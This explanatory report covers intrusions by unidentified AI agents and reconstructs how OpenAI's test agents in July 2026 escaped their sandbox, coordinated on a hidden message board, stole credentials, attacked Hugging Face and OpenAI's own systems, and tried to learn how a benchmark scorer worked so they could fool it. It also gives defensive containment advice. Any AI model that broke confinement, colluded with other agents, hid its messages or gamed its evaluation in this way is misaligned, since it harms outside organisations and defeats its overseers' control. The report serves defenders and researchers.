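# Intrusions by unidentified AI agents: containment, attribution and notification between organisations

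## What changes when the intruder is an AI agent nobody can identify?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* that several harnesses now common in attacks began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences and were later adopted by criminals. When an agent gains unauthorised access to a computer system, which is called an intrusion, the victim may be unable to tell which model the agent runs on, who operates it, or whether any person meant the attack to happen.

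Cases of this kind reached national agencies in the autumn of 2026. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents in November, four of which succeeded. Nobody knows who was behind them, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). At least some of the victims came forward voluntarily, so five is probably a minimum. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

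### How an ordinary intrusion runs

In an invented example, a human intruder attacks a company that sells spare parts online. The intruder first needs a weakness, which is a fault in software or its setup that lets an outsider do what the owner never meant to allow. Here it is in a web application for which the company has not installed the vendor's patch, or fix. The intruder could also have got in through an employee who typed a password into a forged page. In large British organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attacks on applications open to the public, phishing (deceptive messages), misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. That figure comes from the NCSC's annual review, as reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

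The intruder can now run commands on one machine, which security staff call a foothold. A foothold is often worth little on its own, and the machine matters because of the credentials stored on it. A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder is allowed to use a system. Programs need credentials too. The web server, for example, stores one to query the customer database, and a copy works as well as the original. With a few copied credentials, the intruder moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) and looks for an account with wider powers, ideally an administrator's.

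Throughout the intrusion, the intruder needs a command channel to send instructions to the compromised machines and get results back. Few intruders run it from their own address. Most work through an intermediary system, a third party's machine or account, so that the attack appears to come from there. The third party may not know this is happening. At the end, the intruder copies the customer database out of the network. Other intruders encrypt the data and demand a ransom, or shut equipment down, but the earlier steps are much the same.

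### How an organisation responds

The usual reference for what the company should do next is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks the law or security rules or imminently threatens to. The definition does not depend on who caused the occurrence or why, so an agent that strays out of a test causes an incident just as a thief does.

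The work falls into four phases:

- Detection is finding and analysing signs of an attack. Some of these are indicators of compromise, traces such as an address, an account name or a file's digital fingerprint that show a given intruder was present.
- Containment stops the intruder from reaching further systems or data. The parts company disconnects its web server and disables the database credential.
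- Eradication removes every foothold and stolen credential through which the intruder could return, including any account the intruder created along the way.
- Recovery restores the affected systems and brings the service back.

The 2012 edition of the guide drew these phases as part of a cycle that began with preparation and ended with a review. Revision 3 replaces the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, with containment and eradication under Respond. Nelson and colleagues explain the change by pointing out that incidents used to be rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams have to share lessons before it is over.

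Two of the guide's recommendations are harder to follow when the intruder is unknown. Responders should balance quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker for longer, and rank incidents by factors that may include a characterisation of the "threat actor". A company that cannot tell whether it faces a criminal, a state or an out-of-control experiment must set priorities without that factor, and wanting to identify the intruder is a reason to leave it connected.

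### Where an unidentified agent may come from

The developer of a model is the organisation that trained it. The operator is the person or organisation running the agent at the time of the intrusion. Who can stop the agent and who has the records depend on how the developer and operator are related and on where the model runs.

Suppose first that a person directs a hosted model, where every request passes through servers the provider controls. The operator can stop the agent by shutting down the harness, and the provider can stop it by refusing the requests or closing the account, as Anthropic did with accounts behind the campaign it named GTG-1002. The operator's harness can record the commands it ran and their results, and the provider has the model's input and output text, to the extent that it keeps them.

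An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have no such provider. The operator runs it on owned or rented machines, where the developer cannot see it and has no account to close. Only the operator can switch the agent off, unless a company that rents out the machines learns how they are being used and disconnects them. The operator also keeps the logs, so outsiders can read them only by finding them by chance or seizing them. In 2026, during a routine sweep, the security research group Malbear Labs found an attacker's unprotected working directory. It held more than 70 session transcripts from an agent that had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider. The agent used DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* leaves open whether the attacker ran the model or rented access to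 it, and a victim looking at its own network would also have had difficulty telling.

The remaining possibility is that a developer's own agent acts outside its task, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The developer is then also the operator, so it can end the run at once and holds whatever records exist of the agent's instructions, output and commands. This makes the intrusion easier to explain than in the other two arrangements, provided that somebody checks those records. A developer that believes its agent is confined to a test environment has little reason to search the logs for activity on another organisation's network.

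Some operations use both commercial and locally run models. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's threat analysts found a system they called "exploit_agent", which combined leading commercial models with locally run ones. Other attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers, so the account the provider sees may belong to the reseller.

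Researchers at Symantec, a security company, captured an AI agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy service set up to attract attackers. The agent was designed to run on other people's models through exposed servers or stolen keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that this gives the attackers anonymity and spares them account bans. The person best placed to stop the agent is then the owner of the hijacked server, who is also a victim and may notice only the bill. The decoy did not execute the attacker's tools, so the capture is evidence of the design and the attempt, but not of how often the method works.

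### What the agent changes for the defender

The most obvious change is speed. Italy's national response team observed agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours and adapting their actions within seconds, according to The Hacker News. If a company's on-call engineer needs an hour to reach a keyboard, such an agent has already had much of the time it needs.

An agent can also work slowly, because running it for many hours is cheap. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched one Chinese-speaking hacker's agents try more than 1,200 websites and break into more than 100. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, puts a typical successful break-in at around 23 hours of probing and a cost of about US$50. Few human intruders would spend 23 hours on a spare-parts shop, but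 an operator can run many agents in parallel, and agents don't get bored. Obscurity therefore protects small organisations even less than it used to.

An agent can also continue after a failed attempt. When security software blocked one of the tools used against the European telecoms provider, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to. What it achieved is less certain. The more alarming claims, including access to millions of patient records, rest on the agent's transcripts and reports, and Infosecurity Magazine points out that Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked these claims with the victims.

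The change with the least precedent is that an attack may happen without any human knowing about it. How much people know varies by case. The telecoms attacker chose a range of targets, put three machines off limits, and otherwise checked in occasionally with messages such as "Go on". In the operation Google described, no person took part in the intrusion at any stage, but somebody had built the system, set it running against other people's websites, and knew roughly what it would do. When a developer's own agent leaves its task, there may be nobody who knows even that much. Defenders are used to asking what an intruder wants, but in that case there may be no person who wanted the intrusion.

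It is less clear whether agents are harder to spot. The Italian team warns that each action on its own looks like normal traffic, so detection depends on the origin, frequency and order of requests and the volume of data moved. But Google's analysts found that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. They can both be right, because a defender may have far more evidence than a human intruder would leave but find it harder to tell which of it matters.

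### What it leaves unchanged

An agent still needs a weakness to get in, a network path to reach it and, in most cases, a credential to get much further. The agent in the telecoms attack entered through a flaw that the vendor had fixed in August. It then exploited two others, catalogued in 2013 and 2020, and reported reaching the patient database through factory-default credentials. Patching, changing default passwords and closing off internal routes would have hindered the agent and a human intruder at the same points, and revoking a credential prevents either from using it.

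The NCSC takes the same view. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), in which the British technology trade body techUK summarises the agency's annual review. The review covers the twelve months to 31 August 2026, and the agency places the marked rise after that. But in its guidance of 24 November, written with the new attacks in view, the agency still blames leaked or default credentials, misconfigured systems and weak programming interfaces, so the finding seems to have still held in the autumn.

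Google's evidence points somewhat the other way. Its "exploit_agent" system compares widely used software before and after a patch, infers what the patch repaired, then writes and runs an attack on anyone who has not yet installed it. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. Otto does not report how many of the 22 involved AI, so the count is weak evidence about agents. Automation also produces many exploits that fail. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of one pair of patches in October, and most did not work. Still, an agent needs the same openings as a human intruder and gets more attempts at finding them. The number of usable weaknesses is not fixed, and defenders have less and less time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

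### Two organisations, each with half the record

If the intruder in the spare-parts company's network is an AI agent, the company can learn from its own logs which machines ran strange commands, which credentials the intruder used and which data left. That is enough to begin containment. But the company cannot see the instruction the agent was following or tell whether the same agent is inside other companies. The agent's operator has that information or can get it. However, the operator may not know that this company exists, because an agent told to find a certain kind of file, or to attack anything in a range of addresses, picks its own victims.

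Attributing an intrusion means establishing which machine, account, model, operator and intention were behind it. The victim's logs may identify the machine, though often only an intermediary one. Evidence of the rest is usually in someone else's records. Notification means telling a particular organisation that it was or may have been affected. The same gap in records hinders this, because the sender has to know whom to tell. A criminal will not notify the victim, but a model provider or developer might, once it has connected its own logs to that victim.

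Nelson and colleagues address part of this by recommending that every organisation have a way for outsiders to report possible incidents, including complaints that one of its systems is attacking theirs, and that it take such reports seriously. This works if the victim knows where to complain. When an agent works through an intermediary system, the victim complains to the wrong organisation, and a victim that has misjudged what kind of source is behind the attack may never contact the right one. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face considered two explanations, a hosted model whose safety limits somebody had bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model. The next day OpenAI, not yet aware that its own agents were the intruders, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

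## What happened between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in July 2026?

The intrusion started with a test. Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack software, and one benchmark it uses is ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work, so that it could measure their full capability.

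The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software. Many agents shared the store, and it was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages for them.

The table shows what the agents did and what each company knew, with times in UTC. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, and its longer reconstruction of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

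| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package store; one used a leaked token to search Hugging Face | – | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access | – |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Responders traced an alert to the test and let it continue | – |
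| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise and took the store offline | – |
| 7 July | – | Resumed the tests | – |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | – | – |
| 9–10 July | Took over a sandbox hosted on Modal and an account at "Organization 1"; found 14 Hugging Face user credentials | – | – |
| 11 July | Read secrets from a Hugging Face machine (04:38) and ran a first command on one (16:07) | – | – |
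| 13 July | Copied source code, then lost access | – | Cut the intruder off |
| 16 July | – | – | Disclosed the intrusion, model unknown |
| 17 July | – | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data | Heard from OpenAI as a customer |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert (12:03) and began stopping the tests (17:37) | – |
| 20 July | – | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |
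| 21 July | – | Announced its agents' involvement | – |

### Early signals inside OpenAI

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the store, so they did not have to break anything to do this. Over the following weeks, the notes grew into a message board.

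By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the store fetch pages for them from the wider internet, partly using information they had shared with one another. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 13 May another agent from the same experiment, which did have permission to browse, guessed that the missing file came from Hugging Face and used a user's leaked token to look for it. On 26 May agents used leaked tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a small application there that relayed web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion.

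According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents took over two user accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network for a way in, but stressed that nothing showed it had worked. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged.

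Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching this in May could have prevented the July intrusion. He may be right, but the message board is stronger evidence for this than the odd files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which the software developer Willison (2026) compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that OpenAI began training the "highly persistent" experimental model that would drive most of the attack on 11 June. The model had access to the package store and to the messages earlier agents had left there. If somebody had closed the board in May, the model would have trained without it, but a very persistent model might have found the same openings on its own.

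OpenAI had a clearer chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it that something was scanning the research network. The day before, agents in an ExploitGym run had exploited an unknown flaw in the store to obtain administrator rights. Responders traced the scanning to that run and saw that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents in a hacking test routinely scan networks, so the alert may have looked like normal test activity.

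The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the store and it broke down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands, which together meant that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt store running by the early hours of 6 July, without the shared credential and with the known weak points blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

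The responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. OpenAI also accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even before the record was split between OpenAI and Hugging Face, people within OpenAI held separate parts of it and had not put them together.

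### From the test to Hugging Face

On 8 July agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt store, this time by hiding messages in folder names. That evening they used it to ask for public material about the tests that might be on Hugging Face. They used other people's systems to get the non-public material.

The agents' main base was a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power. The customer had put an application for CyberGym, a related security benchmark, on the open internet. Agents first ran code there at 08:30 on 9 July and had full control of the customer's container by the evening. From then on they used the container to send requests, collect results and publish files. Modal has confirmed that its platform and the separation between its customers were not compromised, so the breach was confined to one customer's application.

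The agents also found, in a public archive of leaked text, the credential for a user account at a company OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, attack tools and responses from Hugging Face's services. OpenAI has found no sign that the agents harmed Organization 1's own data or systems.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made the machine processing it return some of its own files. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run the live service. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the machines that process datasets, which Hugging Face calls workers.

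The agents then placed commands for the compromised workers in a public Hugging Face dataset. The workers checked it every five seconds and uploaded their results to it. Anyone tracing the traffic from a compromised machine would therefore have reached Hugging Face first, and then a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack.

Within 13 hours of running code on a single worker, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

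Accounts of the intrusion give different start dates. Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, in the summary of its timeline that Schneier (2026), a security technologist, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It reconstructed those actions from logs on the Modal sandbox, so the count includes two days of preparation. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems, from the first stolen secrets to the last recovered action. A breakdown of the same figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of the actions on Saturday 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day.

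### How many agents took part, and why

The best evidence about the agents' side of the incident comes from three outsiders whom OpenAI let into its offices. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, with its security filters turned off.

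Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. Those that did often had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, which is an accidental flaw in the benchmark. An agent stuck on such a task looks for another way to score.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the board's shared research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents that asked.

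Accounts differ on what the agents were after. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to "steal the test solutions", a sensible inference because the customer datasets they opened appeared to hold such material. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, came to a different view.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and took it to mean that the automatic scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had got it the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched such a check on, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have handed in the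 flags they already had.

The second account is better supported because it explains why agents that already had flags kept looking. The difference matters in practice because an intruder seeking one answer file can stop once it has the file, while one seeking hints about how a scorer works has no obvious place to stop. Neither account describes the agents as trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

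The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was limited in time, scope and access. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence comes from 7 July onwards. The investigation therefore excluded the notes from May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response. The investigators could not question the persistent model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

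The investigators received fairly complete data, including some 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. They tried to trace who wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the result suggested that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts are missing small pieces, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts also contain entries that the agents themselves had falsified, apparently as small trials.

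OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that, while agreeing the wording, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

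The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. The figure of 1,200 is still fairly reliable, because a simple text search can identify the agents that interacted with the board. The figure of 700 is less certain, because it depends on deciding what counts as taking part. The finding on motive fits the messages the investigators quote, but the estimate of how common that motive was also depends on the model's reading.

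### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and created their own privileged workload in another. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

On 16 July Hugging Face said the agents had collected "several credentials". OpenAI's later account describes a wider collection, covering Hugging Face's private network, several cloud services, its code repositories, its internal messaging platform and its production databases, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. On 13 July an agent used one of them to alter a private code repository and propose a change, which set off an automatic build. Nobody merged the change, and no altered software reached users.

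The intrusion affected customers much less. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all with names and files that pointed to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

The agents could have opened much more than they did, so the five datasets don't show the full extent of the intrusion. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised package releases does not prove the intruder was unable to change anything. Little customer data was involved, but this seems to be more because of what the agents were looking for than because anything stopped them. An intruder that wanted to sell data or hold the company to ransom could have used much the same access.

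### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts are consistent with that date. By then the attack was past its peak. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped all at once, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The three investigators do not know why. The remaining agents still did serious damage, copying the source code in the first hour of 13 July.

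Three days later Hugging Face made its findings public. It knew how the intruder had got in, and its logs held more than 17,000 events. It could tell that the intrusion was carried out by an autonomous agent system, apparently one built on a harness for security research and running in a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model the system used or who operated it, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

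OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the messages on their message board, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face when it made its customer enquiry on 17 July.

On 17 July, the companies came very close to discovering that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had read a public description of an agent swarm using a security-research harness. Less than two weeks earlier, its own responders had discovered that agents in a security test had taken over an internal system. Hugging Face would report on 20 July that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store, but OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had already found it by the 17th. Asking whether the agents might be OpenAI's could have connected the two companies' records. That question was much less obvious at the time, because OpenAI believed it had dealt with the July compromise and many others run agents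 in sandboxes.

The delay may have allowed further harm. On 19 July, agents running on yet another internal model found a key and tools that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Others broke out of the store onto the machine beneath it and took control of a cluster, and the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own credential store. If OpenAI had begun searching on 17 July, it might have found the key and tools first. It might not have stopped the other intrusions, because the agents broke out through a publicly known flaw in the operating system.

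An alert at 12:03 that day finally set off a full investigation. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later, but they had not yet found any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they went through files from the account at Organization 1 and found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it had found that the intruder in its own systems had taken them.

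The public knew none of this yet. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had been involved.

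## How can defenders stop an intruder whose source they do not know?

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July 2026, a week before anyone connected it with OpenAI. It could do this because containment works on things the defender owns. Any intruder needs a way in, machines that run its commands, the credentials those machines hold, and a route for instructions and stolen data. The victim can remove or block these without knowing who is using them.

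### Removing what the intruder depends on

Defenders start by closing the intruder's way in. Hugging Face fixed the two faults the agents had used in its dataset-processing service. A team that cannot find the fault quickly can switch off the exposed service until the fault is found. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* advises companies to isolate every service that handles files from strangers, such as document converters and image processors, and to let it reach as few other machines as possible. Isolation also limits the damage from undiscovered faults.

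Closing the entrance does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so responders next isolate the machines it controls. They cut the network connections but keep the machines running, or copy their memory and disks before switching them off, because a shutdown destroys part of the evidence. They also have to check machines beyond the one where they first detected the intrusion. The agents had spread a program across eleven of Hugging Face's machines, and it restarted itself when removed. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a technical commentary drafted with AI models and reviewed by a person, says that deleting the visible copies would not have stopped it.

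Intruders can also add outside machines to a network during an attack. The agents used a stolen key to join the hijacked Modal container to Hugging Face's private network, which made it look like one of the company's own machines. noze reports that the agents could then reach 181 devices on that network, while Kaspersky reports that they registered 181 new ones. Responders would have to inspect 181 existing devices if noze is right, or remove 181 new ones if Kaspersky is, so the network's membership list is one of the first things to check.

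Once the machines are isolated, responders revoke every credential the intruder could have read, whether or not they have seen anyone use it. Isolation comes first because an intruder that can still read a password store will read the new passwords too. Responders revoke so widely because the evidence of theft is incomplete at this stage. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they took. According to noze, a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the encryption.

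Intruders can also create their own credentials. OpenAI later found that on 9 July the agents had got its package store to issue them access tokens valid for a year. Changing the password an intruder first used may not cancel these tokens, so responders have to find and cancel them separately.

Stolen signing keys cause the most trouble. A company's login service uses one to sign identity tokens, and its other services check the signature before letting anyone in. The agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face and used it to sign tokens for themselves. Hugging Face replaced the key, but trackr.live points out that replacing a key does not immediately stop services from accepting the old one, because many keep their own copy of the list of valid keys.

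Suppose a company removes the stolen key from its list at noon, but one service updates its copy only every six hours and last did so at 11:00. That service will accept forged tokens until 17:00. At the pace of the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, an intruder could take about 1,600 actions in those five hours. Expiry dates on the tokens help only if the service refuses long-lived ones, because whoever holds the key can choose the date. The company can force every service to update immediately, but only if it knows which services trust the key. According to trackr.live, few companies are likely to have a record of those services.

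Responders then rebuild any machine the intruder fully controlled, since they cannot trust information from it about its own state. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and checked that its published software still matched the expected digital fingerprints. A check like that matters because a machine rebuilt from altered software is compromised from the start.

The last step is to watch for the intruder's return, and a lack of alerts is poor evidence that the intruder has gone. According to trackr.live, Amazon's GuardDuty, a monitoring service for its cloud customers, comes to treat continued activity from an outside machine as normal and then stops reporting it. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, recommends watching for a few steps that almost any intruder needs: a processing machine opening a command line, a program collecting credentials, unusual use of those credentials,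 and a connection to an unfamiliar destination. Elastic does not claim that its rules would have caught everything the agents tried.

### Why blocking addresses does little

Responders often collect the network addresses an intruder has used and block them at the firewall. This works against an attacker with a few rented servers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so an address could be out of use before anyone had blocked it.

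The agents also worked from other people's machines. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the hijacked container ran code submitted by anyone, without requiring a login. If defenders had blocked only that application, the agents would have looked for another, and blocking all of Modal would have cut off its legitimate customers.

The command channel was even harder to block. The agents used the public datasets on Hugging Face, text-sharing sites, file-drop sites and a service that records web requests. They went through more than a hundred single-use addresses on that service. According to noze, reputation-based filters let such traffic through because the sites have excellent reputations.

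An earlier case looks similar, though the account is second-hand. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a finding by the security company Sysdig about an intrusion on 10 May 2026. An agent used stolen cloud credentials from 11 addresses, all belonging to a service that many legitimate businesses use, and copied out a database in under an hour.

A better approach is to let each machine reach only the destinations it needs. A machine that processes datasets needs only a handful, and the firewall can block the rest. For companies that find this too disruptive, Kaspersky suggests a less restrictive but weaker measure, in which all machines look up domain names through the company's own server and that server blocks lookups of well-known sharing sites. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents looked up names through an encrypted web relay on 12 July, which could have let them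 bypass such a filter wherever they could reach the relay.

Even a strict list of permitted destinations would have left one channel open, because Hugging Face's workers had to connect to Hugging Face. To close such a channel, the defender has to remove the datasets that carry the commands, suspend the accounts that post them, and stop the workers from uploading anything they don't need to. Hugging Face could remove the datasets and suspend the accounts itself because it owned the platform, but a bank whose machines received commands from the same datasets would have had to ask Hugging Face to remove them.

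### How much time the defender has

Hugging Face's reconstruction contains 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. On the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds (86,400 seconds divided by 7,677). At that rate, they would have taken about 160 actions in the half hour that an engineer might need to wake up and reach a keyboard. After an eight-hour night, the engineer would have had about 2,560 actions to read.

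These averages are a better guide to how much evidence there is than to how quickly a defender must act. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many agents were acting at once and that most of their actions failed. The defender's time limit depends on how long the intruder takes to reach the next step that makes it harder to remove, so the defender doesn't have to respond to each action within 11 seconds. The table gives the intervals between these steps, using times from OpenAI's report and from noze's account of Hugging Face's timeline.

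| Time (UTC) | What the agents had reached | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | One command on one worker | – |
| 19:53 | Full control of the machine underneath, with footholds spreading to eleven machines | 3 h 46 min |
| 21:23 | A compromised machine joined to the private network | 5 h 16 min |
| 22:43 | A credential giving administrator access to several clusters | 6 h 36 min |
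| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code | 32 h 43 min |
| 14:14 | Last recovered action | 46 h 7 min |

OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours from one worker to administrative access across clusters is therefore a generous estimate of the time defenders had. According to noze, the decisive credential was in use in less than seven hours, although OpenAI dates its first use to around midnight. But the agents had stolen their first secrets at 04:38 that morning, so a defender who noticed the theft would have had another eleven and a half hours.

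A security team that works office hours would have come in at 09:00 on Monday, nearly 41 hours after the first command and after the source code had gone. An engineer who checked the alerts every morning, including weekends, would have seen them at 09:00 on Sunday, almost 17 hours after the first command, which was also too late. Somebody had to act on Saturday evening to catch the intrusion while it was still on one machine.

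According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signals but did not raise the alert's priority or call the engineer on duty. Kaspersky adds that for several days Hugging Face's defences had been blocking the agents' attempts to reach internal addresses, and nobody followed this up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

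The response would take two hours, assuming five minutes for the page, 25 to reach a keyboard, an hour to understand the alert and half an hour to isolate the machine. That fits within the 3 hours and 46 minutes before the footholds spread, provided that the first command sets off the alarm. If the alarm comes two hours late, the same team would be too late. The team would also have missed the whole of the intrusion that Sysdig described.

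So software has to take some of the first steps. Automatic isolation does little harm where the company can easily replace what it disconnects. If software wrongly cuts off a dataset worker, another can take over the job and a customer waits a little longer. Cutting off the main database stops the whole service, and an intruder that has worked out what triggers the isolation could cause such an outage on purpose. It is reasonable to let software isolate replaceable machines on a strong signal and page a person about everything else.

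For accounts, Kaspersky recommends the milder step of temporarily blocking or slowing them when errors surge, for instance after hundreds of failed logins across four systems in ten minutes. National guidance already allows for such measures. The examples NIST publishes with its Cybersecurity Framework, the basis for its incident guide, include technology that automatically contains incidents and moves compromised machines to a separate network for repair.

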